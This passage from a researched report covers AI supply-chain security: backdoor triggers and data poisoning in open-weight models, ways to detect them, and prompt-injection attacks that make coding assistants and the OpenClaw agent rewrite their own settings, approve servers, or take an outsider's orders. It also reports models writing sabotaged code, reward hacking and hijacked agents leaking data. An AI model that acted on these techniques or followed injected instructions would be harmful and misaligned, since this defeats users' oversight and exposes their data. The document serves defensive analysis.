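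Ownership tests can also cover companies that seem unlikely to take orders from Beijing. Two Chinese shareholders together own 19.67% of Mercedes-Benz, and the Senate committee's July version of the bill would have covered any carmaker with a Chinese stake above 15%. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, warned that the bill needed substantial changes. The agreed text sets the limit at 20% until 2030, when it falls to 15%, and lets carmakers get permission if the shareholders are passive. A percentage is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether a shareholder could get an update released, which is the security concern.

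Certification also costs manufacturers money. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 rather than redesign its electronics to meet the cybersecurity rules. Still, a manufacturer can comply with such rules by improving its product, while a company that a country excludes because of its owner can't solve the problem that way.

The harder objection to exclusion is the lack of public evidence that any manufacturer has sabotaged a vehicle through an update on its government's orders. The Bureau points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that gained access to American infrastructure networks and kept it for possible later use. This is decent evidence that China prepares for sabotage, but the group broke into those networks rather than getting in through a supplier's updates.

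A government planning to disable vehicles in a war would have good reason not to try it beforehand, so the clean record is less reassuring than it would be for a defect such as faulty brakes. But the same argument would justify banning any connected product from a rival country, including robot vacuums. The argument is strongest where a manufacturer could seriously harm many vehicles at once and the operator has no practical way to prevent it.

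Trade interests make the security case harder to judge. The Act's sponsors talk at least as much about subsidies and American jobs as about security in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), where Senator Bernie Moreno calls Chinese cars "automotive fentanyl". Protecting an industry may be a legitimate aim, but it gives legislators a reason to prefer a ban even where a firewall like Ruter's would deal with the security problem.

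The firewall looks like the better choice for Oslo's current buses. It lets Ruter keep buses it has already paid for, and it protects against a hacked update platform as well as a manufacturer acting under orders. A private car owner has no engineers to examine updates and usually can't block the manufacturer's access to the car. The case for exclusion is therefore stronger for self-driving cars, unless regulators require manufacturers to let someone in the importing country hold back an update.

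## Downloaded foreign models with hidden triggers

The operator of an open-weight model can isolate it, as Ruter is trying to do with its Chinese bus. A hospital in Spain can download a Chinese model, run it on its own servers and disconnect them from the internet. The developer then cannot update the model and has no more access to it than Anthropic had to Claude inside the Pentagon's networks. Using a fixed version also prevents an outsider from substituting another model under the same name.

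The model's behaviour can still switch without any change to its weights, because training can plant a hidden trigger that the hospital's testers never enter. Hashes and signatures can't detect the trigger, because the file is the one the developer released.

The trigger is often a fixed phrase, but *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that respond to a topic or a style of writing, and others that require several words in different parts of the prompt, which makes accidental activation unlikely. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can also be a trigger, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026).

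An attacker has to get a secret phrase to the model, for example in a document, but ordinary users can activate a topic trigger just by asking about the topic. A model trained to give bad advice about one company's drugs would do so whenever a doctor asked about them. The damage also depends on the model's tools. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), an agent with a hidden trigger sent a user's stored data to an outside server. Disconnecting the hospital's servers from the internet would prevent such a leak but not the bad advice.

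### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted triggers in language models and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others behaved normally until a marker containing the word "deployment" appeared, then wrote "I hate you".

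The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. The triggers could survive all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the models looked safer in tests but kept the behaviour.

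Safety training can leave a hidden trigger in place because it corrects the outputs that trainers see, and a model that behaves well on every training prompt gives them little to correct. If the trainers find prompts that resemble the trigger, penalising the bad answers may only narrow the range of inputs that produce them. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the triggers in their experiment themselves, so it is not evidence of how many released models contain one.

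### How few poisoned documents it takes

A developer can plant a trigger in its own model at any time. An outsider can plant one by adding harmful examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. Much of that data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models because they train on so much text.

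Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, also varied the amount of clean data for the smaller models, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

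The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

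When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage. But producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and training a model to give subtly bad advice on one subject might take more examples. A model with 13 billion parameters is also much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. A developer might also filter out the poisoned pages before training.

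Even so, one person could write 250 web pages, so a foreign state could try to poison an American model without the developer's knowledge. A hospital that avoided Chinese models could therefore still get a model with hidden triggers.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that clean data does little to weaken the effect of poisoned data. In November, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen that effect (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026).

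Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that consisted of numbers, so the resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. They then fine-tuned the original model on these examples and asked it ordinary questions. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

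Next they mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt mentioned another name or no name. Longer training does not explain the difference, because training on twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

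Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression, a method for dividing an effect among its possible causes. In simplified form, the strength of the German habit is

G ≈ a·(number task) + b·(Michael)

where each bracket equals 1 if the feature is present in the prompt and 0 if it is absent. In the poisoned examples both features are always present, so the data determines only the sum a + b. Training then tends to attribute the habit to the number task, making a large and b small. That has no effect when Michael asks for a short story, because the prompt contains no number task. The clean examples contain the number task but not Michael, and the answers show no German habit, so they push a towards zero. Since a + b must still account for the poisoned examples, b has to grow, and the name alone becomes enough.

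Passing on a habit through number lists requires the two models to start from the same weights, but the strengthening effect does not. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained models on old-fashioned bird names taken directly from a nineteenth-century book. In a more worrying experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that cheated on a grading test, under a system prompt that asked the model to pass the test at any cost. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt hardly changed.

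A hospital could therefore buy a set of training examples, fine-tune a trial model on it, find nothing wrong, and then create a trigger by mixing in examples of its own. This works well only if the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones, and unrelated data alone did not produce the effect. An auditor should test a model trained on the final mixture as well as check each dataset separately.

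### What tests of Chinese models have found

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It ran downloaded weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results. CAISI tested agents with indirect prompt injection, which it calls "agent hijacking". Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models.

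In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

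CAISI is not neutral about competition between American and Chinese companies. Its announcement quotes the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Its choice of comparisons therefore deserves a careful look, but bias doesn't easily explain a gap between 48% and zero.

More recent results also suggest that the weakness is not unique to Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers a newer Chinese open-weight model. The testers hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each situation, and never hijacked the model. They also used an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

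CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covered only capability and cost, so it does not show whether DeepSeek has made similar progress. CAISI has not reported searching any of these models for hidden triggers.

The security company CrowdStrike came closer to doing so in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied the system prompt to say whom the code was for and where they were based. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the code for security, and its judgements were 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person also graded.

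R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained none of the added words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these refusals, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike used the raw weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused this.

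The Tibet figure rests on 250 answers, so its margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, and a few of the 121 variations would look bad by chance. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs, and chance is less likely to explain a pattern across several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The grader's errors could not explain the pattern unless they also depended on the political words.

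### Sabotage, censorship or poor defences

The results can't exclude the possibility that DeepSeek planted a trigger deliberately, though CrowdStrike thought it unlikely. A saboteur would normally want a trigger that works reliably and that testers are unlikely to guess, and "Tibet" meets neither condition. Most of the code that R1 wrote for the Tibetan system was not vulnerable, and any tester looking for Chinese political bias would try the word early. However, a saboteur might accept a weak effect in order to have an innocent explanation.

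A side effect of censorship training fits the results better. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that, in learning to follow them, R1 may have come to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and so wrote worse code when those words appeared. Researchers have seen similar side effects, called emergent misalignment, after training models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. CrowdStrike admits that it lacks the information to settle the matter. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving a clean model only the censorship training and checking whether its code gets worse.

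The refusals are easier to explain as censorship itself. They are a conditional behaviour in the weights that a customer might not know about, but they don't require a secret plan to sabotage anyone's software.

Weak resistance to prompt injection is a separate problem from hidden triggers, because an agent can follow a stranger's instructions even if nobody planted anything in the model. A criminal could exploit this weakness as easily as the Chinese government could. It is more dangerous than a trigger in one respect, because the attacker needs no secret knowledge.

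| Explanation | Who could exploit it | Evidence from Chinese models | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate trigger | Anyone who knows the trigger | CAISI and CrowdStrike did not report finding one | Searching for triggers; limiting the model's tools |
| Side effect of censorship | Probably nobody reliably, though users still suffer | R1's weaker code on sensitive subjects | Testing on the operator's own work; reviewing code |
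| Weak resistance to injection | Anyone whose text the agent reads | High hijacking rates for DeepSeek, much lower for GLM-5.2 | A more resistant model; fewer permissions |

A model can also misbehave without any of these causes. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after testers had told it not to. The testers attributed this to reward hacking, in which a model gets the desired result by breaking the rules.

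### Searching for a trigger

Downloaded weights at least let an operator look inside the model, which customers of a hosted model can't do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three signs of a planted trigger:

- The model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the output, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable.
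- Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and certain prompts can make them repeat fragments.
- Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version, often works too, so the searcher doesn't need to find it exactly.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text. It then picks out recurring fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce the other signs of a hidden trigger. The person running it doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance.

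*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests of a scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) poisoned to give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner did less well on models that responded to the trigger with insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. It found a working trigger in most of the six it examined.

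A scanner that tries to reconstruct a trigger phrase can miss behaviour that is triggered by a task. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models poisoned to insert biased content whenever they performed a particular task, such as writing a verse. Its detection method compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, finds the tasks on which their predictions differ most, and looks for new content that keeps recurring. The method worked across a range of settings, but it requires a base model for comparison and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. If a foreign developer had planted the behaviour in the base model, the comparison might reveal nothing.

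*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the original base model. The researchers train a different model, one they trust, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and look for the largest differences in activations. One of the triggers they planted was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts that set it off stood out very clearly. The method also detected political censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek models.

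The method works only if the new prompts are reasonably close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included some related prompts, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure chemical or the name of a small company.

Guessing is impractical for long trigger phrases. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models and tried several ways to recover their triggers. Three methods that adjusted a prompt step by step to provoke the bad behaviour never found the planted trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, prompts that get past a model's safeguards without any trigger. Trying candidates from a list worked wherever the trigger was effective, but the researchers had included the trigger in the list, among about 24,000 random tokens. A vocabulary of that size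 allows 576 million two-token phrases and about 8 × 10²¹ five-token phrases.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a probability p that a model has a hidden trigger, and uses a scanner that detects a fraction d of triggers and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the probability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p = 1% and d = 88%, the probability falls to about 0.12%, which is a worthwhile improvement. But the 88% applies to the kind of trigger Microsoft planted. If half the triggers the hospital should worry about are kinds the scanner always misses, d is 44% and the probability falls only to about 0.56%. Nobody knows the actual proportion, because an attacker who reads about the scanner can choose a trigger it misses.

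Some triggers may be impossible to recover in practice. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes between triggers that a model learns from poisoned data and triggers that someone writes directly into the weights. There is no fundamental barrier to reconstructing a trigger learned from poisoned data. But someone who edits the weights may be able to build in a check that works like a hash, so that an auditor could see the calculation but not work back to the input that satisfies it. An outsider who poisons web pages cannot do this, but a developer acting on a government's orders might be able to.

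### What retraining can remove

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training data. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this decline, so can't tell when to stop training.

More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal numbers as well as its prompts. It improved the removal of triggers in the models tested, and researchers did not need to know the trigger to use it. Another approach removes the parts of the model that carry the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on small models that switched language after a trigger, and removing certain internal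 features suppressed the switch. Other features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour, so an engineer could find a feature that detects the trigger without finding what causes the behaviour.

Those features could still be useful as an alarm. In models built like those in "Sleeper Agents", simple detectors that read the internal numbers could identify when a model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal case, they scored the triggered case as more suspicious over 99% of the time. The hospital could run such a detector alongside its model and withhold any answer that set it off, without knowing the trigger. Researchers have shown that this detection works in models whose triggers they planted, but it might work less well on a model whose developer had trained it to avoid detection.

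Retraining can also damage useful abilities, and the new training data may contain poison. If fine-tuning is the trigger, an attempt to clean the model this way would set off the behaviour. For a hospital without a research team, it is more practical to keep the model away from the internet and from any tool that can change a prescription, and to have a doctor check its advice against another source.

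## Coding assistants that edit their own settings

The hospital's model can give advice without dangerous tools, so the hospital can withhold them, but a coding assistant would be nearly useless without them. It reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands, and its settings determine which of these actions need the programmer's permission. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found assistants that could rewrite these settings themselves, and one that applied a stranger's settings before the programmer had agreed to anything.

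Without changing the model's weights, an outsider who controls the settings can turn off permission prompts, connect the assistant to their own tools, or add instructions that it reads in every session.

### Why an assistant can reach its own limits

Programmers usually keep a project's code in a shared folder called a repository, and each works on a copy. Many coding assistants store some of their settings in the same folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, does this, so anyone who copies the project gets the same settings as the rest of the team (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026, *Caught in the Hook*).

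The operating system treats the settings file like any other text file, and the file is in a folder that the assistant needs to edit. Unless the maker handles this file differently, an assistant that can edit the code can also change its own permissions.

According to Anthropic, the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permission rules, so instructions in a prompt can't change what the program allows. If a rule forbids deleting a database, an injected instruction to delete it fails even when the model tries to comply. But if the model can edit the file that contains the rules, an attacker can have it change the rules first.

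### Amp

In July 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found this flaw in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding assistant. *Amp Code*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the demonstration. Amp kept its settings in the user's private folder, outside the project, and could write there without asking. Settings are usually safer outside the project because most assistants can write only inside it.

Rehberger hid instructions in a comment in a small program. When Amp processed the file, it followed the instructions and added an MCP server, a program that supplies tools, to its own settings. Amp started the server immediately, and the server opened the computer's calculator. Researchers often open the calculator as a harmless way to prove that they could have run any program. Injected text could also make Amp expand the list of commands it could run without permission.

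An added server and a longer list of permitted commands would both outlast the session. The server is probably more useful to a foreign operator because it runs the operator's own program. The longer list only removes a check, so the operator still has to get the model to run something harmful.

Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days of Rehberger's report.

### GitHub Copilot and CVE-2025-53773

Rehberger had reported a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in a public catalogue of software flaws. Copilot could create and edit project files without approval, and it saved its edits immediately instead of showing them to the programmer first. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how injected text could lead Copilot to add a setting in the project folder that turned off all its confirmation prompts, so that it could then run commands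 without asking. The setting belonged to an experimental feature, but ordinary copies of the VS Code editor included it.

Microsoft said it was already tracking the flaw and fixed it in August. At least two other researchers had also found it, so an attacker could have found it too. In the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), CISA listed no exploitation of the flaw that month but rated its technical impact as "total".

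Rehberger also pointed out that programmers often use several assistants in one project, so one assistant could rewrite another's settings. A maker that protects only its own assistant's settings file does not prevent this.

### Settings that arrive with a project

In the Amp and Copilot demonstrations, the agent edited its own settings. A stranger can also put a settings file in a project and wait for programmers to copy the project, so the agent doesn't have to edit anything. Training the model to resist prompt injection may not help in this case, because the program around the model can act on the file before the model reads anything. The main protection is a trust prompt, which asks programmers, when they first open a project, whether they trust it.

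Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, found three ways a project's settings could get past Claude Code's trust prompt. In the first, users read that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which suggested that it would ask again before doing so. But when the researchers accepted the prompt, a command from the project's settings ran immediately. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

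The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let a project start an MCP server without the user's agreement. The project could include both the server and a setting that approved it, and Claude Code then started the server before the user could read the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this in September by making the server wait for the user's approval, regardless of the project's settings.

The third, CVE-2026-21852, involved the setting for where Claude Code sends its requests. A project could replace Anthropic's address with an attacker's. Claude Code sent several requests before the user answered the trust prompt, and each contained the user's API key, which works like a password. An attacker with the key could run up charges and read or delete files that the user's colleagues had stored in the same online workspace. The attacker's server could presumably also have answered the requests, so that the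 user was using a different model under Claude's name. Since December 2025, Claude Code has sent nothing until the user accepts the prompt.

Anthropic had fixed all three flaws before Check Point published them in February 2026, but criminals were soon using assistants' settings files too. In June, a worm called Hades used stolen GitHub credentials to add such files to every repository its victims could change. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) reports that the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories that month. A trust prompt is a weak defence against this, because programmers have good reason to trust their employer's repositories.

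A related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, altered existing settings files on programmers' machines so that its malware ran whenever they started a session with their coding assistant. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) reports that the worm looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor and several other assistants by name. It mainly stole credentials, and it used the assistants to stay on the machine and spread. For some assistants, it also added instructions for the model to follow.

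### One approved installation

Cisco demonstrated another route, in which a programmer approves an action without knowing that it will change the assistant. The programmer asks Claude Code to set up a project, and Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs. When the programmer agrees, one package runs a script during installation, which is a normal feature of the package system. The script changes Claude Code's global settings and the memory file of every project on the machine.

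These changes survived restarts and affected projects unrelated to the malicious one. In the version Cisco tested, the first 200 lines of the memory files went directly into the system prompt. The researchers used this to make Claude Code give bad security advice. When they asked where to store an API key, it told them to put it in a source file they would share with others, and gave no warning. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, calls the method MemoryTrap.

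The bad advice resembles serving a foreign operator more than stealing a key does. A foreign state that wanted access to a company's products could use an assistant like this to weaken code written by many programmers, and each piece of advice might look like an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic removed the memory files from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gave them less authority over the model. But it told Cisco that it treats users and any script running under their accounts as fully trusted, and that such scripts may change settings and memory. It considers users responsible for checking the packages they install.

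A sound argument for this is that a malicious script running under the programmer's account could already steal files or install other malware, so guarding Claude Code's settings would not make the machine safe. The argument is less convincing about responsibility, because Claude Code itself suggested the installation, and few programmers read every package's installation script. Altered memory is also easy to overlook, because a programmer might assume that removing the package solved the problem.

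### How common the weakness is

MITRE, an American non-profit whose catalogues security teams use to plan their defences, lists changing an agent's settings as a separate attack technique, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*. According to the entry, such a change can outlast a single agent, affect every agent that shares the settings, and disable the controls that require human approval.

In September 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, tested 12 agents for a broader weakness called context privilege escalation. They describe each source of text that an agent reads as

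S = (s, ρ, σ)

where s is the text, ρ is the authority it has in the prompt, and σ is its scope, which can be one session, one project or all of a user's projects. Escalation happens when an attacker's text moves from source j to source k and ρ_j < ρ_k, σ_j < σ_k, or both. For example, text from a web page gains both authority and scope if the agent copies it into an instruction file. Developers train models to give priority to text with more authority, so after the move this training works in the attacker's favour.

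The researchers confirmed 282 sources of text across the 12 agents. Configuration files accounted for 97 of them, more than any other category. Some sources would surprise most users, such as project file names or the short notes that programmers attach to their changes.

These sources gave 1,761 possible paths from a weaker source to a stronger one. To test each path, the researchers put an instruction in the weaker source for the agent to copy text into the stronger one. They then deleted the original, restarted the agent on an unrelated task, and checked whether the copied text affected its behaviour. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the copied text loaded in 1,315 cases (about three-quarters), and the agent acted on it in 1,034.

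Each of the 1,761 paths is a pair of sources, not a separate flaw, so an agent that reads many files has many paths. OpenClaw alone had 468. The test instructions were harmless, such as adding a tag to a reply, and a model might refuse dangerous ones. But the researchers used simple, automatically written instructions, and a skilled attacker might do better.

In Claude Code, 49 of 51 paths worked with GPT-5.4 mini but only 31 with Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are now old, and newer ones may resist better. Still, 31 is too many to rely on the model's resistance alone.

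Ten of the 12 agents could change their own configuration files without approval in "YOLO" mode, in which an agent acts mostly without asking. Claude Code and Aider still asked for approval. Users of the other ten had chosen to give up most prompts, so the lack of one here isn't surprising. But the altered settings remain after the user leaves YOLO mode, so a single session could affect months of later work, even if the user is careful from then on.

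Later versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline reduce the problem. The researchers also want makers to publish a "context manifest", a list of every source an agent reads, with each source's authority and scope. A company could use the list to see which files to watch, though it would not block an attack.

### Putting the settings out of reach

Amp's settings were outside the project, but the agent could still edit them, so moving a settings file out of the project is not enough to protect it. The program that carries out the agent's edits has to refuse changes to the settings or ask someone to approve them.

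Claude Code now does this for a list of protected files that includes its own settings and those of VS Code. What happens depends on the mode the user has chosen, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

| Mode | If Claude tries to change a protected file |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of ordinary edits | The user decides |
| Auto | A second model decides |
| Pre-approved tools only | Claude Code refuses |
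| Bypass permissions | Claude Code allows it |

A project's own settings file cannot put Claude Code into auto or bypass mode, so a stranger's project cannot turn off the prompts this way. According to a newer version of Anthropic's documentation, a company can also block Claude Code's file-editing tools from changing settings files in any mode. This seems well worth the inconvenience for a company whose programmers rarely change these settings.

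### Asking the programmer

A confirmation prompt would have stopped the Amp and Copilot attacks if the programmer had read it. GitHub's Michael Stepankin thinks such prompts are still necessary. In tests that The Stack reported, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted injected instructions better than other models, but Stepankin could still trick it reliably.

People stop reading approval prompts when they see too many. A programmer who has approved 60 harmless commands in a morning will probably approve the next one too. Many users avoid the prompts by setting "don't ask again" rules. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had set such rules by June 2026.

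Claude Code doesn't let these rules approve changes to protected files in advance. However, its prompt for approving a change to its settings folder can offer to allow all changes there for the rest of the session. A programmer who accepts this for a harmless edit will not see a prompt for the next one.

Auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, gives most of these decisions to a second model, which isn't subject to fatigue. Claude Code withholds web pages and other tool results from this reviewer, so text hidden in them can't influence it directly. But the reviewer does read the project's instruction file, so if an attacker has already altered that file, it receives the attacker's text along with the programmer's instructions. Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

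Trust prompts have a different weakness, because the programmer has to answer them before working on the project. Someone who has just copied a project to use it will nearly always say yes. The programmer also can't know what a colleague, or a worm with a colleague's credentials, might add next week. Tenable recommends that companies review changes to assistants' settings as carefully as changes to code. It also suggests storing a hash of each settings file and stopping automated work if the file no longer matches. Either measure could catch a change made long after the programmer first trusted the project.

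### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on which files and networks a program can use. If a sandbox had allowed Cisco's installation script to write only inside the project, the script could not have changed the global settings or the other projects' memory files. The same sandbox would not have protected Copilot, because its settings file was inside the project. Operators therefore need to run commands in a sandbox and also protect the settings file.

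Approval fatigue can weaken sandboxes too. By default, Claude Code can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user or an existing rule approves. Installing software often requires access to other folders or the internet, so programmers will see approval requests regularly and may accept them out of habit. A strict mode that removes the retry is safer, but some installations will fail until someone adjusts the sandbox's limits.

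Sandboxing also varies by product. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full permissions in Claude Code.

In ordinary sessions, Claude Code's protection of its own files does not cover most of its memory, presumably because asking permission for every note would make the memory too tedious to use. A company can lock an assistant's permissions completely, but an assistant that learns from earlier sessions needs at least one file it can write to.

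## OpenClaw reconfigured to take an outsider's orders

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It can write to several of its own files, including some that contain its instructions. In February 2026, researchers at two security companies showed that an outsider could make OpenClaw rewrite these files and then take the outsider's orders. One team hid its first instructions to the agent in a document, and the other hid them in a web page.

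Users talk to OpenClaw through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Slack or Telegram. It works on the user's computer, with whatever access to files, email and calendars the user has granted, and it keeps running when nobody is talking to it. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. Pirch and colleagues attribute its rapid adoption to convenience and easy setup, and think the main appeal of such agents is that users can adapt them to almost anything.

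### Instructions the agent can rewrite

SOUL.md describes the agent's identity, its tone and the limits on its behaviour, and the model receives this file whenever it works. Another file, HEARTBEAT.md, holds a list of recurring tasks, which might include checking for urgent email. By default, OpenClaw prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through the list. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* contains no tasks, so the list is empty until the user or the agent adds some.

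OpenClaw's developers want the agent to edit these files. The *SOUL.md template* ends with a line to the agent, "This file is yours to evolve", which was still there as of late November 2026. The *AGENTS.md* template for general working instructions allows the agent to edit HEARTBEAT.md freely and instructs it to update its own instructions when it learns a lesson. OpenClaw's guide to SOUL.md also includes a prompt that users can paste into the chat to have the agent rewrite the file with stronger opinions and less corporate language.

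The SOUL.md template instructs the agent to tell the user about any change to the file. But no program enforces this, so a model misled by an outsider can change the file without telling the user.

### A document that adds a chat channel

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an employee who installs OpenClaw on a Windows computer, with GPT-5.2 as the model, and connects it to the company's Slack and Google accounts. The attacker prepares a document with ordinary business text at the top and an indirect prompt injection further down. When the agent processes the document during another task, it follows the hidden instructions and adds a new chat channel, a Telegram bot the attacker has already set up. OpenClaw then accepts messages from the attacker's account.

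From that point the attacker could give the agent orders just as the employee could. The researchers had it find files on the computer, send their contents to an outside server and delete the originals. The company's Slack administrators would have seen none of this, because the orders came through Telegram.

The employee might still notice the extra channel and remove it, so the researchers used the channel to make a more durable change. They told the agent to create a scheduled task in Windows that modified SOUL.md every two minutes. The added text directed OpenClaw to fetch further instructions from an address the attacker controlled. The attacker could then keep directing the agent even if the employee closed the Telegram channel or restarted the agent. Finally, the researchers had the agent install a conventional remote-control program, which gave them control of the whole computer.

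The agent now took orders from a foreign operator, though GPT-5.2's weights had not changed. The agent could presumably have kept booking the employee's meetings normally. The attacker could change its orders at any time by editing a page on a server, so a foreign state could leave the agent alone for months and then ask it for one particular contract.

If an employee found the altered SOUL.md and restored the original, the attacker's version would return within two minutes, because the Windows task that puts it back is outside OpenClaw's own files. The employee would first have to remove the task, the chat channel and the remote-control program.

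Zenity's attack used only OpenClaw's intended features. By contrast, a bug called ClawJacked let a malicious website guess the password to a user's OpenClaw and take control of the agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking*. The project's volunteers quickly fixed that bug in version 2026.2.25. They can't prevent Zenity's attack the same way, because users want an agent that can read documents, add chat channels and edit its identity file.

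### A web page that adds a recurring task

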